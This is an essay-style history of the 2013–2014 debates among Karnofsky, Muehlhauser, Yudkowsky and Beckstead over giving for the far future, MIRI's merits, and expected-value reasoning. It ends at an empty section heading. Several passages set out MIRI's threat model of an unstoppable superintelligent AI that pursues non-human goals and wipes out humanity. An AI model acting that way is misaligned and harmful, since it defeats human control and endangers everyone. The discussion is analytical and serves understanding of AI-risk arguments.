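# Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky on future-oriented philanthropy, 2013–2014

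## The conversations, the people and the 2012 critique behind them

In February 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence, published a 19-page conversation about where people should give their money. The participants were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI whose essays had attracted many of its donors. They disagreed about whether someone who wants to do as much good as possible should try to improve the far future instead of helping people alive now, and about whether MIRI was a good place to donate.

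Muehlhauser announced the text on 21 February as an email conversation that the participants had edited into a single, streamlined one. It is easy to confuse with the in-person discussion that the same three men recorded on 16 January. At the head of the February text, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser describe it as "heavily edited" and warn that joining the emails together may have introduced continuity errors. The text is therefore good evidence of what each man was willing to publish under his name, but weak evidence of the order in which they said things or of who conceded to whom.

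People still read the exchange largely because of what Karnofsky did next. GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's research arm for new causes, grew into Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, and in 2016 he publicly changed his mind about that risk. He stepped down as chief executive in April 2024 to study the security risks of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to his profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), the journalist Ezra Klein introduced him as the best representative of the "dual and sometimes warring impulses" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Those impulses are to support charities that have passed randomised trials and to work on speculative threats such as AI. At the time of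 the emails, Karnofsky was recommending the first kind of giving and had only begun to look into the second.

GiveWell searches for outstanding places to give and publishes its reasoning in full. In *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, Muehlhauser (2013) put the donations that followed its advice in 2012 at about $9.6 million. One of its top charities was the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets. In these conversations, "AMF" is shorthand for any well-understood way of helping people. GiveWell Labs had looser criteria. In the same interview, Karnofsky explained that it looked for causes that were important, tractable and not crowded, whereas GiveWell had traditionally looked for proven charities. He said GiveWell Labs was still far from making concrete recommendations.

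GiveWell also advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so the argument could affect actual grants. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Yudkowsky asks how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on dangers such as bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky replies that he would need less than Good Ventures has.

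MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Many of its supporters came to it through the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of more than a million words of essays on rationality and AI, and through LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around them.

### Five conversations in a year

The February emails are the fourth item in a series.

| Date | Participants | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2013 | Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin | Phone discussion of flow-through effects; audio and transcript |
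| 27 October 2013 | Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei | Recorded meeting on MIRI's strategy; 62-page edited transcript |
| 16 January 2014 | Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky | Recorded meeting on existential risk; 41-page edited transcript |
| Early 2014 (published 21 February) | Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky | Emails; 19-page edited dialogue |
| 2014 (posted 18 August) | Karnofsky, Beckstead, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky | Follow-up emails, with highlights |

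"Flow-through effects" are the indirect and later consequences of helping people, such as what a healthier population goes on to build. In May 2013, Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* that economic development and "general human empowerment" tend to improve the world in ways that nobody foresees. If he was right, giving out bed nets might also benefit the far future. Neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky joined the August call on the subject; Shulman, then a MIRI research fellow, was the institute's only participant. Kaufman transcribed the call from the audio in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). MIRI reported that the five participants agreed more research on such effects would be valuable but saw a risk that progress would be hard, and GiveWell chose to work on other things for the time being.

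Karnofsky called the October meeting. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he opens by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy, and that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics there. Steinhardt drafted the summary. Yudkowsky thought it put several of his views badly and sent back his own versions, which Steinhardt set beside his own wording. MIRI explained when it published the result that the participants had then dropped a couple of points because they could not agree on the phrasing. The summary is therefore a fair but incomplete guide to where the two sides differed.

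By January, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were the ones confused about Karnofsky's views. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records in its first minutes that Yudkowsky had only just discovered he should have been searching for "global catastrophic risk", not "existential risk", to find out what Karnofsky thought. Muehlhauser had previously guessed wrong about Karnofsky's views. This time Karnofsky wrote the summary and picked the highlights, and the other two edited the summary. MIRI cut and paraphrased the transcripts of both recorded meetings, partly to keep some matters private, so a quotation from either may not be the speaker's exact words.

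The February emails have no summary. Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the highlights for the last item, *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Beckstead, 2014). He describes its emails as a follow-up to the earlier conversation between Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

### The critique of May 2012

The background to the meetings with MIRI was a long post that Karnofsky had published on LessWrong almost two years before. GiveWell's followers kept asking it to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why it would not recommend it. The post draws heavily on an earlier exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI supporter, which GiveWell (2011) had published. Amodei, Beckstead and Tuna commented on a draft. The post became the most-upvoted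 article on LessWrong at that point.

Karnofsky began by restating MIRI's case. Within 20 to 100 years someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably act to maximise some measure of value, its "utility function", and nobody will be able to stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of the possible ones, so unless the builders take great care, the machine will pursue something else and wipe us out. The world therefore needs, before anyone builds an AGI, a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give such a machine goals that are good for people.

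Karnofsky made three main objections. The first was that even if MIRI succeeded in producing a formal argument that its machine was Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it, the chance of catastrophe would still be above 90%. The formal definition of safety might not match what the programmers meant. Even if it did, their values might turn out disastrous in some way they had not imagined. The machine might also have the right goals but a faulty picture of the world. Karnofsky borrowed a comparison with cryptography from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove their schemes secure, and they still find that a proof was wrong or that it proved the wrong thing. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed for no trial run.

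His second objection was that MIRI had ignored "tool AI", a safer kind of system that would work out answers and display them for people to use instead of acting on its own goals.

Karnofsky's third objection was that MIRI's scenario depended on many specific developments, above all a sudden jump from today's specialised programs to general intelligence. If specialised programs kept improving, they might change the world so much before then that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Alternatively, Friendliness might come with competence, since programmers already judge whether software is intelligent by whether it does what people find helpful. He again gave a probability of over 90%, this time that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

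Karnofsky did not calculate either figure, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first. He concluded that MIRI's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it had any, it would increase the risk. But he was closer to MIRI's views than most of its critics were. He listed the doubts that outsiders raised more often (AGI may be far off, may be less powerful than MIRI thinks, may prefer to bargain with us) and wrote that if those were the only objections, he would find the case strong.

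The second half of the post is about the institute itself. Karnofsky wrote that it had few impressive endorsements given the importance of its claims, and that it avoided tests of its own ability, such as trying to invent something commercially useful. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, but he saw no achievements to justify that. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but thought that good essays about rationality no more prove that their author is rational than good essays about basketball prove that their author can play. The staff appeared to spend most of their time on blogging and rationality training and little on Friendliness theory. In 2009 the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

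Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes made MIRI worth funding even if its chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument as a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff settles every decision, and noted that Yudkowsky and other MIRI leaders rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later use, partly because withholding it would give MIRI a reason to improve. He called the cause itself relatively promising, and it was already on GiveWell Labs' agenda.

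Karnofsky also said that persuasive replies might change his mind, as might better achievements or endorsements for MIRI. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if MIRI's director or board formally endorsed them. If the arguments persuaded him, he said, he would probably try to raise money for MIRI.

### What MIRI conceded and what it disputed

Muehlhauser had seen the post in draft, and Karnofsky noted at the top that Muehlhauser considered the complaints either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments, Muehlhauser went further, writing that before September 2011 MIRI had no strategic plan, no working donor database and hardly any tracking of what its projects cost. He also listed what he had since put right. Yudkowsky replied that the improvements could not have happened without more funding.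 Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of them were cheap and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running non-profits, and that the institute had lacked "general rationality". That is a remarkable thing for a director to write about an institute that taught rationality, and it largely settles the organisational half of the dispute in Karnofsky's favour. Nate Soares, who took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, answered questions online that year as So8res and still referred people to the critique for examples of the old institute's "obvious mistakes".

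MIRI conceded much less on the substance. Yudkowsky's reply, dated 12 June 2012, dealt almost entirely with tool AI and argued that building such a system safely would take the same specialists. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance, with 90% confidence, that careful people would fail. Muehlhauser answered point by point on 10 July. He argued that the first objection shows only that Friendliness theory would reduce the danger by a limited amount, which MIRI had always said, and that it counts against the work only if a safer route exists, so it depends on the second objection. That seems right, and Karnofsky concedes as much when he moves from the first objection to the second.

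Muehlhauser answered the third objection by saying that the case did not need a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what we want, that research can improve the odds, and that the research may take a long time. This argument is more modest than the one Karnofsky had attacked and harder to dismiss, but it gives less reason for MIRI in particular to do the work. Muehlhauser also wrote that MIRI had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

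### Why Karnofsky had seemed "tight-lipped"

The 2012 post explained Karnofsky's view of MIRI but not his view of the far future, and readers kept accusing GiveWell of dodging the question. At the start of the February emails, he agrees that he had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous". He writes that this was because people kept asking him for probabilities and he was unhappy to endorse either a small figure or a large one, not because of public relations.

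To show how this had felt, Karnofsky wrote a mock dialogue between GiveWell and a composite LessWrong reader. GiveWell announces that it has found ways to save lives. The reader is interested but will not follow the advice, because he thinks future people have value. Karnofsky, puzzled, says he does too. The reader asks why he doesn't recommend work on existential risk, and Karnofsky answers that he knows nothing about it and would not know where to start. The reader suggests MIRI, which has spelled out its case in detail, but Karnofsky finds the case weak. The reader then resorts to an "even a chance" argument, and Karnofsky replies that Yudkowsky himself calls that reasoning invalid.

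The reader then demands to know how likely we are to colonise the stars and how much that would be worth. Whatever Karnofsky answers, the reader will be able to accuse him of not caring about future people, of claiming an absurdly small probability with more precision than any human brain has, or of believing that bed nets are the best path to space. The reader looks forward to quoting him, and Karnofsky decides to be vague.

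He held none of these three views. He valued future people as much as present ones, though he was unsure whether creating a person is as good as saving one. He recommended bed nets because he had studied them and could see the good they did, and he had not studied the far future. He admits that he sometimes made things worse by translating his position into his questioners' terms, which may have led him to exaggerate what bed nets do for the long run. He thinks the conversation would have gone better if the reader had said that he had looked into MIRI for a long time and knew enough to depart from advice meant for donors who had not. GiveWell could also have been clearer about who its advice was for.

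The dialogue condenses many arguments as Karnofsky remembers them. He dates the feeling to about 2009, yet the script alludes to his 2012 post. Yudkowsky did not recognise the people in it. When Karnofsky mentioned LessWrong readers who had pressed asteroid risk on him, Yudkowsky replied that his own image of those readers was nothing like that. But the misunderstanding was real, and it extended to the two men themselves. Yudkowsky assumed in these emails that Karnofsky had not read the Sequences. Karnofsky said he had read about 80% of them, and he had already written in 2012 that he had read the vast majority. Near the end, he asks Yudkowsky to tell people who ask why Holden likes AMF that he honestly doesn't know, and only then to offer a theory.

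## How much the far future should count in a decision to give

At the January 2014 meeting, Karnofsky stated what he took to be the other side's premise: if people colonise the stars, some enormous number N of them will live there, and bringing that future about is as good as saving N lives now. In the transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues, he suggests that N is something like 10⁵⁰. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he thought creating a life was worth only some reasonable fraction of saving one. MIRI's summary puts the fraction at 10% or more.

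The fraction hardly matters when N is large. If N is 10²⁴, the fraction is 10%, and a donation raises the chance of that future by one in a trillion, the donation does as much good as saving 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis and reasons by expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability) will therefore judge almost every use of money by its effect on the far future.

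Karnofsky accepted the hypothesis for the sake of argument during much of the meeting, but he did not believe it, partly because he thought N was guesswork. Yudkowsky asked him for the probability that most of the value that will ever exist will come from beyond the solar system. Karnofsky said it was high insofar as the question made sense, but that the question might well be incoherent. He also raised the Fermi paradox, which is that if spreading between the stars is feasible, it is odd that nobody seems to have done it. Yudkowsky had no solution and left the paradox out of his calculations because he could not think of a physically plausible obstacle that would stop a thousand different species. Karnofsky suspected that knowledgeable technical people would side with him, and said he would easily change his mind if they did not.

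This is therefore an ordinary empirical doubt, and he admitted he had not thought much about it. By itself, it also does little to weaken the case for giving weight to the far future, since even a 1% chance of a very large number of future people keeps the expected number very large.

### The painting

Karnofsky also had a deeper doubt about creating lives. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, the dirt being today's suffering. He would very much like to clean off the dirt, but he was less sure that he wanted a larger painting. Its value might rise with its size for a while and then level off. He might value each happy life added to today's world at 0.2 of a life saved, and still think a happy civilisation of N people only three times as valuable as one of seven billion, even if N is far more than 21 billion. The N lives hypothesis assumes that value keeps rising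 at the same rate however large the population becomes, including at sizes for which Karnofsky said his morality had never been "stress-tested".

Yudkowsky admitted to similar suspicions about himself. He could imagine preferring a future in which seven billion people divide the galaxies among themselves to one in which quadrillions of happy people fill them. But he would prefer it only if it were better than the crowded future, so the value of the crowded future is a lower bound on what is at stake. Karnofsky agreed but still had doubts about how high that bound was.

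Yudkowsky then gave an example in which a common chemical causes painless, fatal heart attacks, and someone in the past who could have cleaned it up objects that longer lives only make the painting larger. If Karnofsky disagreed with this person, Yudkowsky argued, he must value extra life as such. Karnofsky said he probably would disagree, but that lifespans had only doubled so far and he was less sure about a hundredfold increase. The example shows only that value has not flattened yet, which Karnofsky had already granted, whereas the hypothesis requires that it never will.

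Even so, Karnofsky conceded that a civilisation with roughly a thousand times today's population, in which life was as good as it could be, would be worth more than saving everyone now alive. If so, the far future outweighs the present even if value levels off as the population grows.

Yudkowsky finally appealed to what Karnofsky would think if he could visit the future. He relied on the principle that people who can predict how their opinion will change should change it now, and he was sure that anyone who saw an intergalactic civilisation would find its value obvious. Karnofsky predicted that in ten years he would probably see what was wrong with the argument. The principle cannot settle the dispute because the two men predicted different changes in Karnofsky's opinion.

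### Catastrophe and extinction

Some of the January disagreement was over the definition of "existential risk". Karnofsky used the term to mean an event that kills everyone more or less at once. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser used it to mean anything that leaves humanity drastically short of its potential, even if this happens slowly, as it would if humanity never settled space.

Karnofsky thought it was not worth separating extinction risks sharply from other global catastrophes. He drew a pie chart for bioterrorism and another for climate change, each with a large area for catastrophe and a thin slice for extinction. He argued that nobody really knows why living standards took off with the Industrial Revolution, so any disaster that interrupted the rise might end it for good. Yudkowsky replied that if the value of the whole future is 1, an event with a 90% chance of destroying it has an expected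 loss of 0.9, and an event with a 1% chance has an expected loss of 0.01, a ratio of 90 to 1.

Yudkowsky accepted the pie charts. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but objected that nobody could estimate the slices well enough for such ratios to guide a decision. The slices were similar for the two dangers he drew, but the ratio matters if the slice for some other danger fills nearly the whole pie, as Yudkowsky believed it did for AI.

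### What "Astronomical Waste" establishes

Karnofsky traced many of the arguments he found frustrating to *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. Bostrom observes that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy people in the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a vast number of lives worth living. He concludes that humanity should put safety first, meaning the probability that colonisation happens at all, even though a utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, might conclude that humanity should hurry.

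If the stars can support life for another billion years, a delay of ten million years loses about 1% of the total, no more than the expected loss from a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing everything. Bostrom used "waste" to mean the loss from delay, but many writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss if humanity never expands, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

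People kept citing Bostrom's paper to Karnofsky as proof that donors should fund work on extinction risks. He objected that the paper does not address whether such work is neglected, so it cannot show where the next dollar would do the most good. Yudkowsky agreed that the inference "can't possibly be right". He said that a sane world would spread its giving, and that beyond some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go to the Against Malaria Foundation or elsewhere. But he doubted that Bostrom had made this mistake. After checking the paper, he reported that everything in it seemed correct, though he could see why they would all now want a caveat that charities explicitly working on existential risk are not necessarily the best way to secure a good future.

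Karnofsky was right about how people used the paper but less fair to the paper itself. He remembered it as having no caveats, but its abstract addresses "standard utilitarians" and openly relies on "some plausible assumptions". The paper also compares speed with safety rather than comparing charities. Karnofsky's point about neglect has lasted. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and are not sure the argument would hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

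### When two views of the world disagree

A colleague of Karnofsky's at GiveWell thought that nothing they did would affect the far future, and that they should relieve present suffering. Suppose a donor finds this view and Yudkowsky's equally plausible. On the colleague's view, a grant for health saves ten lives, and on Yudkowsky's, a grant for the far future saves ten billion. A donor who maximized expected value would give all the money to the far future, even if they gave Yudkowsky's view only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Karnofsky would not favor a view because its made-up number was bigger. He said he was closer to giving the two equal weight.

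Yudkowsky likened this to Bostrom's "parliamentary" model, in which each view gets a voice in proportion to its plausibility and the voices negotiate. He granted that the method resists Pascal's mugging but suspected it would work badly if everybody used it. Karnofsky thought it would work better than simply following the view with the biggest number, which he said makes it easy to justify stealing money to give to charity.

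To show what could go wrong if an altruist weighted inner voices only by their probability, Yudkowsky imagined a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $10, against a gain of $1. If a million people each took a ticket, they would gain $1 million in total and cost others about $10 million. The altruist would still take the ticket, because the voice that objects would get almost no weight.

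Karnofsky replied that he treats robust and non-robust probabilities differently. The ticket's odds are robust because Yudkowsky had stipulated that people can see the losses occur at the expected rate. In such a case Karnofsky would decide by the size of the harm, which he discounts only when the probability is a wild guess.

This answers the example but not the underlying worry, because some rare disasters are real and have no track record. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could so blatantly violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions that lead to maximising expected utility, without bad consequences somewhere. He thought the rule justified too much, since a donor who attends to certainty and ignores scale might as well help whoever is standing nearby instead of giving to AMF.

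All three men rejected Pascal's mugging, so none of this was a dispute about it. Yudkowsky wanted it on record that he had invented the term to name a problem. He and Karnofsky also rejected the habit of saying "I have no idea, so I must allow at least one chance in a thousand". In the February emails (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), Karnofsky applies this objection to Bostrom's argument. He is not confident enough to give the argument a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰, but does not see why he must therefore act on its conclusion.

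Yudkowsky put AI risk above 50%, but the chance that one donor's money averts the danger is tiny by anyone's estimate. A donor who shares his view of AI therefore still has to decide how to treat a very small probability.

### Beckstead's smaller future

In the follow-up emails, Beckstead argued that the far future can matter most even without the premise Karnofsky was resisting, that creating a life is worth some fixed fraction of saving one. Suppose that people mishandle climate change and make the future 1% worse for ever. If future civilisation is large enough, that loss outweighs any short-term gain, and the people who suffer it will exist either way. Karnofsky thought Beckstead was probably right about the far future, but said the argument favoured general improvements to the world, perhaps even bed nets, more than work against extinction.

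He also proposed that preventing extinction could count as saving only five times the world's present population. He thought this figure, which he called "5*N", would lead to most of the same conclusions as an astronomical one. N now meant the people alive today, not the people of the far future.

Beckstead suggested testing the 5N valuation on refuges, shelters in which a few people could survive a global disaster. He expected it to make them look plainly foolish, but withdrew that claim after doing the calculation in the comments under the published emails. With 10 billion people and a multiplier of 5, extinction counts as the loss of 50 billion lives. If the risk is 1% and a refuge removes a thousandth of it, the refuge saves 500,000 life-equivalents on average. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $2,000 per life-equivalent, half the roughly $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill later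 assumed for bed nets. Beckstead's best guess was that real refuges would do worse. But his calculation shows that Karnofsky's doubts about an astronomical N were not enough to rule out work on extinction, and that the estimates of risk and cost matter more.

Karnofsky and Beckstead also argued about whether Karnofsky could avoid guessing probabilities. In Karnofsky's example, an investor buys Apple shares because of a 10% chance that the company will launch a wearable computer within two years and sell over ten times as many as it has sold iPads. Karnofsky bets against the shares because he thinks the new chief executive is bad. He said that the investor had made a wild guess about the computer and that he himself had not. Beckstead answered that the bet commits Karnofsky to a probability below 10% whether he thinks about it or not, but granted that Karnofsky had not relied on that probability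 to decide. Both points are correct. An outsider can infer a probability from almost any choice, but the person choosing would not necessarily do better by starting from one.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky named the method behind that example in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each quantity and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions, limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain.

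Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. The sequence thinker cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% for weak evidence and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation. They cut the space estimate by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for track record. That leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, and a guess about the value of colonising space can easily be that high. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one point for the space charity, then lets the vaccine charity's advantages in organisation, expert opinion and track record outweigh it. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing". A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times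 as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

Karnofsky defends the cap partly by describing how chains of reasoning fail. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to be worth buying, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. Their product is between 0.1% and 11%. If the true probability of just one condition is 1 in 100,000, the product falls to about one in a million at best. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters combine several models and distrust the one whose result differs most from the rest. He also imagines a drunk man who has convinced himself by argument to jump from a height. The man would do better to distrust any argument for such a strange act than to adjust its numbers with the same impaired judgement.

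The method's main weakness is that it depends on "robustness", which Karnofsky admitted he had not defined precisely. Roughly, it is the chance that a view would survive more information and better thinking. A cap is also a serious mistake whenever the extreme argument is right. Karnofsky had himself dismissed several ideas as naive chains of logic that he later considered extremely important, including the views of future-minded effective altruists about which global catastrophes to worry about. He thought the world as a whole needed more sequence thinking, since it produces new ideas, but he used cluster thinking for the final choice. He advised people trying to persuade him to make their arguments less uncertain, because repeating how high the stakes were would not move him.

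### Later answers to the two worries

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the far future. They must answer both of Karnofsky's objections, that nobody can foresee such effects and that the case depends on tiny probabilities.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue that people can have a lasting effect by changing the odds of a permanent outcome, even if they can foresee nothing else. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green. Nobody can predict its path, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. Extinction is permanent in this way, and rule by an AI with bad goals may be too. In the AI case a large population may exist either way, so the argument does not depend on the value of creating lives, as Beckstead had said.

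Greaves and MacAskill also ask whether people today are missing the most important considerations. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a careful reasoner can include a catch-all for whatever she has not thought of, and still act rationally on what she knows. This would not satisfy a cluster thinker, since Karnofsky's main objection is that people cannot correct for what they have missed by adjusting their own model.

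When discussing tiny probabilities, they run their calculation with three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes nobody ever leaves Earth and there are no digital minds.

| Lives saved, or equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
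| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety beats bed nets. The AI safety result depends on judging that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill consider these figures conservative but acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports them, so they are the kind of numbers Karnofsky would cap. They also say that the argument may not work without their treatment of very small probabilities.

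Estimates vary enormously even for asteroids, which Greaves and colleagues call the most scientifically robust case. They estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would cost $400 per life saved, assuming 10¹⁴ people are still to come. For the same number of people, the asteroid figure in the table works out at more than $3 million per life, about 8,000 times as much. The projects differ, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how likely asteroids are to wipe out humanity and how far spending would reduce that risk.

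## Whether a donor who knows little should choose malaria nets

Estimates that differ by a factor of thousands are little help to a donor who cannot check them. Karnofsky had this donor in mind when he defended AMF in the February emails. He claimed that people who understand AMF but have not studied existential risk should give to AMF until they understand existential risk better, even if they value future people as much as present ones.

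Yudkowsky took Karnofsky to be making a different claim, that searching for the most lives saved per dollar in the short term will also find the charity that does the most for the far future. He thought this wildly unreasonable. He granted that the best charity for the far future may not be MIRI, and may never have heard of existential risk, but he did not accept that it could be AMF. Karnofsky replied that he was not making this claim, though he found it less unreasonable than Yudkowsky did.

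Karnofsky gave the example of a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend next week doing whatever work would benefit Africa most. Leaving aside the option of donating his earnings, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend the week working as a dentist. He thought a full-time financial analyst with $10,000 to give in December was in a similar position. He suggested that the real dispute was whether reading the Sequences qualifies the analyst to give competently to reduce existential risk, and he thought it usually did not. He believed that before considering MIRI an outstanding place to give, a donor should either know its staff and their record better than Karnofsky did, or have made a serious effort to get the best criticisms from people who understand AI.

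The example leaves out an important difference between time and money. A dentist's week is useful mainly in dentistry, but a donor can give money to someone who knows more, or keep it for later. In 2012 Karnofsky himself advised donors who cared about existential risk to save their money for later. In the emails he excludes that option by assuming the donor will give this year.

Yudkowsky called the clarified claim "vastly more reasonable", though not necessarily true, and asked Karnofsky to distinguish it clearly from the other claim. Karnofsky said this was hard, and that he would do better to write a post on the far future that people could quote. He published *The Moral Value of the Far Future* in July 2014.

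Yudkowsky still thought AMF was plainly the wrong answer. He said he might be promoting work on nanotechnology if he had never heard of MIRI, or a fusion reactor design called the Polywell if he had never heard of existential risk. Even if he cared most about poverty today, he might prefer the economist Paul Romer's special economic zones. Karnofsky agreed that the best giving opportunity would probably look more like MIRI or Romer's "charter cities" than like AMF. But he did not know which such project was the best, and he expected most of them to fail close scrutiny, so he thought AMF "beats a random guess".

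Whether a donor who knows little should choose malaria nets depends on how the donor treats a small chance of doing much more good. Suppose ten exotic projects look alike, nine are worthless, and one does 1,000 times as much good as bed nets. A random choice among the ten does 100 times as much good as bed nets on average. Knowing little is therefore not enough reason to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. The donor must also either expect bad projects to do real harm or refuse, as Karnofsky did, to let a guessed number like 1,000 dominate the decision.

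### Theses P and Q

Karnofsky also appealed to history, and Muehlhauser asked him to distinguish two claims he might be making, labeled P and Q in the text. Both are about who deserves more of the credit if humanity's long-term prospects look bright.

- **P** credits people who chose fairly well-understood, near-term ways of doing good over people who worked on speculative long-term projects, such as most plans reaching 20 or more years ahead.
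- **Q** credits people who thought as Karnofsky did over people who thought as he would have to think to support MIRI on the information he had. He believed that he would have to rely on little more than confusion about probabilities.

Karnofsky accepted both P and Q but held Q much more strongly. He considered P a general presumption that detailed knowledge of a project could outweigh, as it perhaps rightly did for some of MIRI's supporters. Q was why he had found so many of MIRI's fans unreasonable, including some who had read all the Sequences.

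Q is easy to accept, but it is not an argument against a donor who has thought carefully about a speculative project. P would count against such projects in general, but Karnofsky offered no survey of past successes and failures to support it.

### The Federal Reserve and the person deciding

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky might be repeating one of Yudkowsky's own mistakes. In 2009, Yudkowsky had written on LessWrong that the best plans economists could devise would probably have no effect or a bad one, and that President Obama's stimulus would achieve nothing positive. He could not name a particular flaw, but he suspected economists' models were wrong because so much had gone differently from what they predicted. He included the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in this judgement.

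By 2014 he had read many economics blogs and adopted market monetarism, a minority view that the central bank should keep total spending in the economy on a steady path. He still thought the stimulus was the wrong policy. But he now believed that the Federal Reserve had turned a second Great Depression into a recession, and could have made the recession milder by doing more of the same, earlier and faster. He thought that, according to both mainstream economics and market monetarism, there would have been a depression if officials had shared his doubts in 2009 and dropped their plans.

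He concluded that people who distrust a field should not assume its advice is no better than doing nothing, unless they can identify a specific harm. He thought they could identify one for multivitamins, because the typical pill mixes useful nutrients with harmful ones. He saw this mistaken assumption in the argument that Friendly AI research is as likely to backfire as to succeed, and wrote that "this kind of epistemic despair really doesn't work in real life".

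This is a fair warning, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Yudkowsky had to infer from economic models that a depression had been averted. Central bankers could also learn from many earlier recessions, while people working on Friendly AI had no earlier case.

Karnofsky replied that he did not know enough about Friendly AI research to justify spending resources on it that he could use on something he understood better. He said the same was true of the many MIRI fans who had learned about the subject mainly from MIRI. He denied holding the view Yudkowsky was attacking, that the research was equally likely to help or harm, although in 2012 he had said something harsher about MIRI's own work.

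Karnofsky argued that what is rational depends on the evidence available to the person deciding. He would never tell the Federal Reserve to do nothing, because it was the institution best placed to know what to do. But in his view, if someone had offered Yudkowsky control of it in 2009, Yudkowsky should have handed it straight back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke. Yudkowsky accepted that this was different from the argument some of Karnofsky's fans had made to him, and he promised to remember the correct version.

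No one was obviously in charge of AI risk in the way that Ben Bernanke, as chair of the Federal Reserve, was in charge of US monetary policy. Yudkowsky thought that hardly anyone else was trying to address the risk, while Karnofsky suspected that better-placed people were already working on it somewhere.

### Broad market efficiency

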